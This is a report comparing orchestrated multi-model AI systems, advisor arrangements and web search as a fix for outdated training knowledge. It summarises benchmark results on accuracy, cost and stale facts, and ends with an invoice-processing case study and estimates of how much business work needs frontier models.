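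The two Sakana AI papers tested the same seven models under the same output limits on three sets of questions that neither system had trained on, so the results are comparable:

| System | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 46.7% | 35.1% | 75.3% |
| TRINITY | 50.0% | 35.8% | 76.8% |
| Conductor | 66.7% | 37.8% | 81.3% |

The system that writes instructions did better on all three tests. The maths test has only 30 questions, but the results suggest that good instructions help more than a good choice of model.

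The Conductor writes its plan before it sees any results. This is a weakness for longer jobs, since most of Opus's contribution in Koh and colleagues' experiment came from revising the plan. Nielsen and colleagues trained another version that could read the outcome and write a second plan. It scored 2.2 points higher on the programming test, where GPT-5 had done unexpectedly badly and in its second plans it assigned more work to Claude and Gemini. It scored one point higher on science and no higher on maths.

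AOrchestra is closest to the payroll example, because its orchestrator creates each sub-agent when it needs one. It decides what the sub-agent should do, which earlier findings to pass on, which tools to allow and which model to use. It cannot do any of the work itself. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, ran Gemini 3 Flash as the sub-agents on the 165 GAIA questions and changed the orchestrator:

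| Arrangement | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone, simple harness | 49.1% | $0.07 | $0.14 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B directs Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0% | $0.36 | $0.63 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B directs Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | $0.68 | $0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash directs Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 | $0.99 |

Training raised the small orchestrator's score by 11.5 points but almost doubled its cost, because it tried to delegate 56% more often. It still scored 11.5 points below Gemini 3 Flash in the same role and cost just as much per correct answer. By the break-even rule, the trained 8B model is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs less than about 95 cents. Gemini 3 Flash is a fast-tier model, so this experiment supports using a fast model as the orchestrator, but it also shows that a much smaller one performs worse.

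A single agent using Gemini 3 Flash in a better harness, OpenHands, also reached 66.1%, with only four fewer correct answers than the team with the trained 8B orchestrator.

The orchestrator helped partly by deciding what each sub-agent needed to know. On 50 of the questions, the team scored 96% when Gemini 3 Flash selected the relevant findings for each sub-agent, 86% when sub-agents received only their instructions, and 84% when they received everything. The gaps are only five or six questions, but they support writing careful briefs rather than copying the whole conversation.

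### What the training requires

The four systems learned different things and needed different amounts of training:

| System | What the researchers trained | What it learned to decide | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | An 8B model | The next tool or model to call, and what to ask it | About 4,000 synthetic tasks plus reasoning questions, on 16 high-end GPUs |
| Conductor | A 7B model | The whole plan, including each model's instructions | 960 problems, in 200 rounds of 256 samples |
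| TRINITY | Fewer than 20,000 parameters | The next model and its role | 1,500 to 40,000 complete runs |
| AOrchestra | An 8B model | The next sub-agent's instructions, findings and tools | 2,000 recorded runs with Gemini 3 Flash in charge |

Even a small model can take a lot of computation to train this way, because each practice run also calls the larger models. If each of the Conductor's samples was one complete plan with three steps, its training required about 150,000 calls to other models. TRINITY's trained part is tiny, but each run could involve up to five calls. Xu and colleagues chose a training method that works with few runs. It makes random changes to the parameters, tests each version, and combines the best ones. TRINITY scored 61.5% on the coding test when trained this way, and 25% when trained with a standard reinforcement learning method on a similar budget.

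The first three systems also need tasks whose answers software can check, such as maths problems, coding tests and database changes. The purchasing manager's contract is not such a task, so a lawyer would have to assess hundreds of contracts and write down the correct findings before training could begin. AOrchestra needs no reward because it imitates recorded runs, but a stronger orchestrator has to produce those runs first.

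A cheaper option is to improve the orchestrator's instructions and leave the model unchanged. In each of five rounds, Ruan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study six runs and rewrite the instructions. With several models available as sub-agents, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The accuracy gain amounts to only five more correct answers, but the method took just 30 practice runs. It resembles the approach in *SwarmBench*, where notes from GPT-5.4's runs helped weaker orchestrators.

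A small model can also advise a stronger one instead of directing it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained an 8B model to advise a stronger financial research agent from Samaya AI, the company where he works. The small model reads each question and suggests, for example, which company filings to check, or warns that a missing figure is not the same as zero. It was trained on the agent's past mistakes on questions with graded answers, so its advice points to details the agent tends to miss rather than supplying information the agent couldn't find. On 220 questions written by finance experts, the advice raised the agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. Running the agent at higher effort raised it to 56.0%, and the advice cost 37% less than the higher effort setting.

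The highest scores in these studies came from teams that included the best models of the time, but that doesn't prove a team always needs a frontier model. After further training on random selections of models, the Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the same limits while directing only open models.

### Fast models that ask for advice

A company can use the advisor arrangement without training a model itself. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by The Decoder, Sonnet 5 doing the work with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software tasks, at 63% of the cost. Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 about once per task. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* also puts the pair within 10% of Fable 5.

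Sonnet 5 costs a fifth as much per token as Fable 5, but the saving is smaller than that difference. Sonnet 5 probably used more tokens, and Fable 5 has to read the whole transcript whenever it gives advice. The saving may have shrunk since then, because Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5. If token use stayed the same, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5.2 as its advisor would cost between 63% and 79% as much as Fable 5.2 alone, depending on the advisor's share of the bill.

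In Anthropic's April 2026 results, advice from Opus 4.6 more than doubled the score of a fast model, Haiku 4.5, on the BrowseComp web search test, from 19.7% to 41.2%. According to Anthropic, Haiku with advice still scored 29% below Sonnet 4.6, the next tier up, working alone, but it cost 85% less.

Anthropic also reports that advice from Opus raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a coding test by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost by 11.9%. This comparison is less clear because Sonnet used reasoning when it worked alone, but had reasoning turned off and was given special instructions when it had an advisor. Some of the saving may come from those changes rather than from the advice.

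### Knowing when to ask

In Anthropic's arrangement, the cheaper model decides when to consult the stronger one. That is risky if the cheaper model can't detect when it is going wrong, as happened with Haiku 5.5 in Zettl and Gosmar's experiment. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore had a separate controller, ARIA, make that decision. Gemini 3 Flash did the work at low effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised at high effort.

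ARIA is a table with 24 entries, not a language model, for deciding whether to ask for advice or carry on. The decision comes before each new instruction, whenever the work stalls, and just before the team delivers its answer. The entry used depends on how far the task has progressed (four stages), whether the last output showed an error, showed none or didn't exist (three cases), and whether the team has already had advice (two cases). Each entry compares the average results of asking and carrying on.

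The controller learns these averages from about 150 practice runs on 20 to 50 tasks. A run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a small penalty for each request for advice. For software repair, the penalty was about 0.03. Suppose runs in one situation succeed 50% of the time with one request for advice and 40% of the time without one. The average score is then 0.47 with the request and 0.40 without it, so ARIA asks. It can ask up to four times per task.

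The researchers compared ARIA with other ways of using the same two models. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task, averaged over three runs:

| Who decides when to ask | Software repair | Command-line tasks | Phone-company customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Gemini 3 Flash alone) | 18.0%, $0.23 | 21.3%, $0.20 | 72.5%, $0.13 |
| The team's own orchestrator | 29.3%, $0.32 | 30.0%, $0.37 | 87.5%, $0.15 |
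| Chance | 28.0%, $0.35 | 30.7%, $0.45 | 85.8%, $0.21 |
| Fixed rules | 41.3%, $0.43 | 34.7%, $0.55 | 83.3%, $0.18 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $0.44 | 34.7%, $0.50 | 93.3%, $0.19 |
| Nobody (Gemini 3.1 Pro alone) | 62.0%, $0.92 | 51.3%, $1.22 | 98.3%, $0.56 |

When the team's own orchestrator chose when to ask for advice, it did so only about once every two tasks, and roughly two thirds to three quarters of its requests came in the last third of the work. ARIA asked 2.8 times per software repair, often earlier. Timing also mattered. When the team asked at random moments, almost as often as with ARIA, it solved 28% of the repairs, compared with 48% with ARIA.

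Sonnet 5 may not share this weakness. Anthropic designed its advisor tool for its own models and supplies instructions on when to use it, while Sowietzki and colleagues tested only one pair of Gemini models in one harness. But a company that lets a fast model decide when to ask for advice should check how often the model asks, and whether it asks before committing to a wrong approach.

Fixed rules are a reasonable alternative for a company without practice tasks. The experiment's rules called for advice at the start, when work stalled, and before delivery. Anthropic suggests similar moments for its coding agent. The rules matched ARIA's success rate on command-line tasks and came within seven points on software repair. They did worse on customer service, where ARIA made most of its requests mid-conversation. The best moments to ask therefore depend on the kind of work.

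Routing and cascades were less efficient. On software repair, a router solved 30% of the tasks at $0.50 per task, which was more than ARIA cost. A cascade in which Gemini 3 Flash checked its own work solved 52% at $1.19 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 62% at $0.92.

ARIA can only react to errors that software can detect. If the payroll searcher returned a repealed rule, the output would show no such error. The controller could still learn that it is worth asking the advisor just before delivery, as it did for software repair, where more than half of its requests came at that point. The advisor would then have to spot the mistake in the transcript.

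The working model also has to follow the advice. In 58% of ARIA's failed repairs, the main cause was that Gemini 3 Flash ignored relevant advice. A language model classified the failures, and people checked a sample. Raising the limit from four requests to ten and asking at every opportunity led to more successful repairs, but ignored advice then accounted for 71% of the failures.

Advice therefore let ARIA recover between 44% and 81% of the difference in success rates between the two models, for less than half the cost of using Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout. By the break-even rule, ARIA is the better choice only if a failure costs less than about $3.40 on software repair, $4.30 on command-line tasks, or $7.40 on customer service.

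## Tests of web search as a substitute for recent training

A stronger advisor doesn't help if the fact in question changed after its own training ended. Companies that keep an older orchestrator usually count on web search instead. Search corrects most outdated answers to simple questions about the present, but only if every step in this chain succeeds:

1. The orchestrator notices that its answer may be out of date.
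2. It searches, or asks a sub-agent to search.
3. The searcher opens a page that has the current answer.
4. The searcher relies on that page rather than on older pages or its training.
5. The orchestrator receives the answer with its date, and uses it.

Most of the harm from an orchestrator's early training cutoff occurs at the start and end of the chain and in the brief it writes, because a sub-agent running a different model can do the other steps.

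### Where a model's knowledge ends

Model makers publish one cutoff date per model, but a model's knowledge often becomes sparse well before that date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMLagBench* with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could have answered them reliably before the event. They had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to look for dates at which a tested model's average score dropped abruptly.

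| Model | Cutoff according to its maker | Cutoff according to the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs come from separate stages of training. But at least eleven of their models, from nine companies, had their first drop in the second half of February 2023, so the questions may simply get harder at that point. Either way, a model can have patchy knowledge of the last year or two before its official cutoff.

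Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, as GPT-OSS-120B's answer shows. Small models may also be less likely to decline questions they can't answer. On questions about events after its last drop, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 declined to answer 46%, while the 4-billion-parameter version declined 13% and mostly guessed.

### Noticing that an answer may have changed

Some questions depend on recent information but contain no word such as "current" or "latest". Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's apparent knowledge cutoff. The model's answer applied outdated American standards with higher thresholds and expressed no doubt.

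Models usually do search when a question clearly requires it. Kale (2026) found that four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of such questions. On ordinary requests, they differ enormously. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. They then repeated the prompts that had led to a search, this time with search turned off, and had a language model score the factual accuracy of both answers out of 5:

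| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search made three of the four models more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often, became slightly less accurate, but its answers were more complete. All four scored higher on the prompts they answered without using the available search tool, which suggests that they are fairly good at skipping searches they don't need.

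Instructions can influence whether a model searches but not fully control it. OpenAI's older o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those for GPT-5.3-chat, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat. A developer can get more reliable results by having the harness start a search for every request that involves rules, prices or office-holders, whether or not the orchestrator initiates one.

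An older model may also have worse search habits, apart from its older training data. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) put 90 questions from potential buyers to seven generations of OpenAI models, with web search optional. The share of the average answer that came from training knowledge fell steeply once reasoning models became the default, and was 14% by GPT-5.6. The paper also cites Kaya (2026), who counted ChatGPT's searches on business accounts. Among runs that used search, the share that tied their queries to the current year rose from 6% to 87% over three model generations between January and May 2026.

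A confident answer is poor evidence that a fact is still current. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected dated histories of 1,342 facts, such as who leads a government or coaches a team. They tested six open models with training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Given one fact that had changed since the cutoff and one that hadn't, methods for detecting uncertainty or likely errors picked out the changed fact about half the time, which is no better than chance.

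The models' internal activations did contain a usable signal. A simple classifier trained on them ranked the changed fact higher 80% to 93% of the time. In a simulation where a system could check only a fifth of its answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, while a method based on how often such facts change found 49%. A company that rents its model cannot read the activations, but it can use the second method by listing the kinds of fact that change often and always checking them.

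### Searching without opening a page

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) is the most direct test of search on changed facts. The researchers collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff of any model they tested. These were 62 changes to drug labels, 52 financial facts, 47 sports transfers, 43 deaths, 13 changes of company officers and 8 reclassified chemicals. Each fact has an old and a new value, so they could tell outdated answers from other mistakes.

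The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, a fast-tier model, with OpenAI's own web search. Without search, Luna answered 103 open questions and got 24 right (23.3%). With search, it answered 201 and got 188 right (93.5%).

To compare models fairly, they then gave Luna and six open-model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. The page with the correct answer was always among the ten. On simple questions such as which club a footballer plays for, the results were:

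| Model | Correct answers, of those given | Accuracy | Searches with no page opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's search | 188 of 201 | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 179 of 195 | 91.8% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 201 of 213 | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 159 of 172 | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 165 of 173 | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 160 of 174 | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 163 of 182 | 89.6% | 56.5% |
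| Qwen3-8B | 133 of 155 | 85.8% | 76.0% |

The last column covers all of the study's prompts, not just the simple questions. The accuracy figures leave out questions that a model declined to answer, which makes the weaker models look better than they were. GLM-5.3-Flash gave 201 correct answers and Qwen3-8B gave 133, a much bigger gap than the one between their accuracy percentages.

The shared results also made the task easier than real searching. For 62 of the 223 facts in this part of the test, the search engine's top ten results did not include the correct page, so the researchers added it.

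Many wrong answers came from the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. In one case, the model was told that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

Across all models, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it. Part of that gap could be because the weak models are the ones that skip reading. But a further experiment on 50 sports claims suggests that reading itself helps. When the models had to find the page among the search results, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times out of 50, and gpt-oss-20b did so 11 times out of 47. When the same page was already in the prompt, Gemma never endorsed the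 claim in 50 attempts, and gpt-oss-20b did so once in 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

The risk of relying on extracts depends on the subject. For sports transfers, the extracts contained the new club for 72% of the facts and the old club for 70%, so a model that read only extracts often saw both. For drug labels, the extracts contained the new wording for only 8% of the facts. Contract rules are more like drug labels, since the answer is in a clause deep in a long document. A developer should therefore instruct a searcher that looks up regulations to open the official text every time.

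When the researchers asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. An orchestrator could therefore catch most outdated answers of this kind by opening the cited page and comparing it with the agent's report, even if the orchestrator's own training is old.

### Preferring new evidence to old

Some models still gave the old answer even with the right page in their context. One cause seems to be that the question comes first, followed by perhaps thousands of words of web page. Walters and colleagues took 157 checks that models had failed and repeated the full question after each page, which corrected 41 of them. Repeating the question takes very little extra compute, and a harness can do it automatically.

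They also measured how strongly each layer of three open models favoured the old club and the new one as the models answered questions about transferred players. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club was ahead in some upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the output. The page had influenced the model but had not suppressed the old answer enough. In Gemma 4's failures, the old club led throughout the upper layers. These measurements describe the failures but do not prove what caused them.

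On harder searches, a model's old knowledge also affects what it looks for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined agents on the BrowseComp web search test. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly within four attempts. In a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents, every model based more than half of its queries on its own guesses rather than on something it had read. Even after finding a document that supported the answer, the four models measured used it less than a third of the time.

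The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that each depend on a fact from the previous 90 days. Scores were 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, although the two sets took people about the same effort. Recent training therefore helps an agent search as well as answer, because the agent can better guess where to look. This matters most for long investigations and less for the payroll rules, where the searcher can start from an official website.

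### Documents that disagree

Search results often contain both old and new versions of a fact. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using 144 questions from three existing test sets. GPT-5.4, the best model they tested, answered 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without. These scores are probably too low, because some of the reference answers had gone out of date.

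To locate the cause of each failure, they first checked whether the model's search had returned all the necessary evidence. If not, either the query was poor or the search engine had missed the right pages. Separately, they gave the model only the correct documents and asked again. If it still failed, it had misread them. If it succeeded, they added the other search results, and a new failure meant that those had distracted it. One failure could have causes both in the search and in the reading:

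| Model | Failures with a cause in the search | Failures with a cause after the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 100% |

Most of the later failures came from distraction. The samples were small, at about 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging from the percentages and significance tests. But the difference is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

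The quality of the search tool still mattered. GPT-5.4's score fell from 70.1% with OpenAI's search to 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both below its score without search. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved with every search tool. A company should therefore test a strong model with a cheaper search service before switching to that service.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues turned off live search and gave the models fixed sets of documents that always included the correct ones:

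| Other documents in the set | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages, and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus old claims with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, because choosing the newest document usually gave the right answer. Problems arose when the newest document was about something else. One question was who had the most Grammy wins for album of the year, a record that sound engineers hold. A 2026 page listed Taylor Swift as having the most wins, but only among artists. Someone looking for German payroll rules could make the same mistake by relying on a newer page about Austria.

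The models also relied heavily on documents' dates and website names. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the website names of reliable and unreliable documents lowered it by 23.6 points. When some documents contained false claims, having the model judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. This step didn't help when all the documents were genuine.

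### How a brief can carry an outdated assumption

A good search agent can still return the wrong rule if the orchestrator's brief names it. Suppose new rules on passing payroll data to outside companies replaced the 2021 rules in March 2026. An orchestrator whose training data ends in January 2026 writes this brief: "Find official sources for the three clauses that the 2021 rules require in a contract with a payroll supplier."

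The searcher finds the 2021 rules, which are still online, and returns three clauses with links to an official website. Its report describes the 2021 rules accurately. The orchestrator sees that the sources are official and that the clauses match its training data, so it approves a contract that breaks the new rules. Opening the cited pages wouldn't reveal the error unless they included a notice that the rules had been replaced. A searcher with more recent training might have noticed the problem, but looking for one wasn't part of its brief.

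The orchestrator could write a better brief, such as "Today is 5 December 2026. Find the rules now in force in Germany on passing payroll data to an outside company. I know of rules from 2021, which may have been replaced. Open the official text and give the date each rule took effect." It can write this without any information about the new rules, as long as it allows for the chance that its own information could be old. The harness can remind it by adding today's date and the model's training cutoff to its instructions.

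Walters and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving models lists of facts about a person or a drug, with one outdated line among the true ones. In some prompts they asked whether the list was accurate, and in others they asked only for sources:

| Model | Missed the outdated line when asked about accuracy | Never flagged it when asked only for sources |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.9% | 6.2% |
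| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.4% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 27.2% |

Six of the seven configurations did worse when asked only for sources, as in the first payroll brief. The two fast-tier models, Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, did best on that task, so questioning a brief doesn't require an expensive search model.

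Stating the old fact as known can do more harm than presenting it as a claim to check. For their study of the models' layers, the researchers began each prompt with a list labelled as what the model knew about a player, including the player's former club. The question came next, then the player's current Wikipedia page, and finally an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club in 34 of 57 cases, Qwen3-8B in 13 of 53, and Gemma 4 31B in 9 of 71. When the prompt had included the page but presented the old club as a claim to check, gpt-oss-20b endorsed it in 1 of 50 cases. The unfinished sentence left the models little room to weigh the evidence, so a normal brief would probably cause fewer errors. But an orchestrator should still present what it knows as something to check, not as background.

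The report back to the orchestrator has to include dates too. A rule's effective date matters more than the date of the web page, since an official website may publish a rule months before it applies. If the report gives the rule without dates, an orchestrator with older training may treat it as a mistake.

### Reports that go out of date during the work

A search result can also expire while a team is still using it. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe this with a simple formula. If facts of a certain kind change at a constant average rate λ, the chance that one still holds t days after a search confirmed it is:

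e^(−λt)

For facts that change once every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. About 90% of them still hold after three days and 37% after 30 days. However good the original search was, only a new check can reduce the risk that a fact has since changed. That risk is negligible for a contract review that takes ten minutes, but greater for an orchestrator that reuses a sub-agent's report from last month.

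Models have been poor at judging when to look something up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user later asked a related question. They varied the time between the lookup and the question, from moments to much longer, and asked people whether the agent should look again. They then compared 18 models' choices with the people's, on a measure where random choices score 50%.

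The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps on the messages, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models looked things up more often when they saw timestamps, whether or not enough time had passed to justify it. A general reminder that time had elapsed made little difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but had little effect on most of the others. Extra training on when to look things up helped every model that received it. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A company can avoid the problem by having the harness attach an expiry date to each report and repeat the search after that date.

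### What search cannot supply

Search can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to apply it. Merimi and colleagues separated these steps by inventing 128 decisions, such as a choice of restaurant, and news that might affect them. In one case, a user asks at lunchtime for somewhere to eat at 20:30, and a later notice announces a power cut in the restaurant's district. The news should change only half of the decisions.

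All three models in the main comparison made the right decision every time when they received only the notices that required a change. When they also received related notices that didn't require a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 99.2% of cases, Qwen3-235B in 70.3% and Ministral 8B in 59.4%. Never changing any decision would have scored 50%. The two weaker models abandoned every plan where a related disruption had ended before the activity began. They had all the facts but misjudged when each one applied. A weak orchestrator could similarly reject a contract because of a rule that has already expired.

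Tests in other fields also show that search narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models without closing it. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), access to the scientific literature raised Gemma 4's score on 250 nuclear fusion questions from 34.7 to about 49, still below the four best models, while GPT-5.4 gained little. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tested agents that answer users from a collection of documents, found that agents need to reason carefully about the documents as well as find them. It also suggests that only the latest reasoning models can take full advantage of being able to search the files freely, so an older model may also search less well.

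### Old and new models with the same search

No published study appears to compare two equally capable orchestrators, one with old training data and one with recent data, using the same search and sub-agents. The ideal test would train the same model twice, with different cutoffs. Existing tests come close, but each leaves something uncontrolled.

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested many models on news from November and December 2025, giving each the same search tool and up to five searches and five page visits. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% across models, harnesses and search limits. The questions are meant to cover events after every model's training cutoff, so the test measures skill at searching rather than the benefit of recent training.

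*LiveSearchBench* (2025) varied the age of the facts instead. As expected, retrieval helped small models much more with facts from 2025 than with facts from 2021, but the models were still less accurate on the 2025 facts. The researchers built both sets of questions in the same way, but the newer questions may also have been harder.

Walters and colleagues report the most encouraging results for older models. OpenAI's official cutoff for gpt-oss-20b is in mid-2024, more than a year and a half before Luna's. With the same search results, gpt-oss-20b answered simple questions at least as accurately as Luna. But it was far worse at noticing the outdated line in a list, which is closer to what an orchestrator has to do. The two models also differ in ability, so the cutoff may not explain this gap.

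The live-search results of Hu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of cutoff and capability:

| Model | Training cutoff | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | August 2025 | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 29.2% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
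| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

With search, the larger GPT and Gemini models scored 12 and 14 points higher, respectively, than smaller models with the same training cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 4.6, although its training data ended seven months earlier. The search tools differed, and 144 questions are too few to measure small effects, but capability seems to have mattered more than a few months of training data. By the break-even rule, GPT-5.4 mini's lower token cost justified its extra errors only if a wrong answer cost less than about 58 cents.

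## How much capability business tasks need

If capability matters more than recent training, a company has to work out how much capability its work requires. Routine jobs with a stable procedure often don't need a frontier model, as long as a developer adapts the software around the cheaper model. The strongest models still do better on harder coding jobs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that did the task themselves, so it applies more directly to sub-agents than to orchestrators.

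### Rating tasks by complexity

The broadest estimate comes from the Wharton School and the consulting firm Accenture, which published *What Does Agentic AI Really Cost?* on 16 November 2026. They started from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026) puts the starting material at more than 18,000 tasks and work activities in 923 occupations. After weighing how much human interaction and physical activity each task involves, the researchers kept 11,339 that an AI agent could take on. They scored each one on five measures:

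- the number of steps that depend on one another
- any laws, regulations or audits that the work must satisfy
- the number of computer systems involved
- the use of confidential data
- the amount of data required

*Most work doesn't need the Ferrari of AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the tasks it examined were routine enough for cheaper models. In each of 19 industries, 6% to 11% of the work that agents could do would typically need a frontier model. In life sciences, the complex tasks included drafting patent applications and developing quality-control systems for production. Enrolling people in programmes and drafting copy scored lower on complexity.

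The researchers rated the tasks but did not test any models on them, so the 90% figure is a forecast. The scores also reflect more than difficulty. James Crowley of Accenture, a co-author, told Gerut that a task can be complex because of the regulations or the number of systems involved. Legal requirements make mistakes more expensive, but they don't always make the work harder. Sensitive data may even be a reason to choose a smaller model that the company can run itself.

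The bigger problem is that the framework rates tasks one at a time, while an orchestrator handles whole jobs. If 6% to 11% of tasks are complex and a job consists of ten tasks picked at random, 46% to 69% of jobs contain at least one complex task. The real share is probably lower because complex tasks tend to occur together, but the 90% figure still doesn't show that a cheap orchestrator could run 90% of a company's jobs.

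Counting tasks can also understate how often a company needs a strong model. In capital markets, technology and aerospace, companies' most frequent tasks tend to be the more complex ones.

In March 2026 the same Accenture partners forecast that agents would bring one real client, a $60 billion company, about $6 billion in extra annual revenue and $1.7 billion in annual productivity gains, according to Fortune (2026). In the November report, a company with 100,000 employees and 35 agents would spend between $155 million in health care and $520 million in insurance over five years, or roughly $0.9 million to $3 million per agent per year. Accenture earns money by helping companies deploy AI, so it benefits if they buy more agents, whichever models those agents run on. This interest gives little reason to doubt the split between cheap and expensive models, although a low estimate of running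 costs does make agents easier to sell.

Eric Bradlow of Wharton, another author, believes that most companies use their most sophisticated model for the whole workflow, though this is his impression rather than a survey result. Mane recommends asking which model each step needs to go to, instead of which model is best.

### An invoice test in which the premium setup came last

One study did run models of different tiers on the same business task. Teo, in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, describes a system of agents that investigates errors in supplier invoices and passes a case to a person when it can't resolve it. He and a co-author built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a company that handles over $75 billion in invoices a year. They tested four setups on the same 44 invoices. Teo gives these results for three of them:

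| Setup | Resolved without a person | Invoices not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model, premium document reader | 91% | 4 |
| Budget models | 95% | 2 |
| Mid-tier models | 100% | 0 |

The ranking depends on a gap of four invoices between the premium and mid-tier setups, and only two between the premium and budget setups. If the premium and mid-tier setups were equally good and differed on four invoices, all four would favour the same setup one time in eight. The study is reasonable evidence that cheaper models could do this job, but weak evidence that the expensive one was worse at it.

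Every failure happened while the system was looking for duplicate invoices, which required it to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged. Hedging counts as a failure if the goal is to resolve invoices without a person. But an unnecessary referral takes staff only a few minutes, while a missed duplicate can cost the company the full amount of the invoice. A company should count these two errors separately before it picks the model with the highest resolution rate.

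One setup kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. Computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text before it could start. The earlier comparison of list prices doesn't account for this extra work, so the models need to be tested together.

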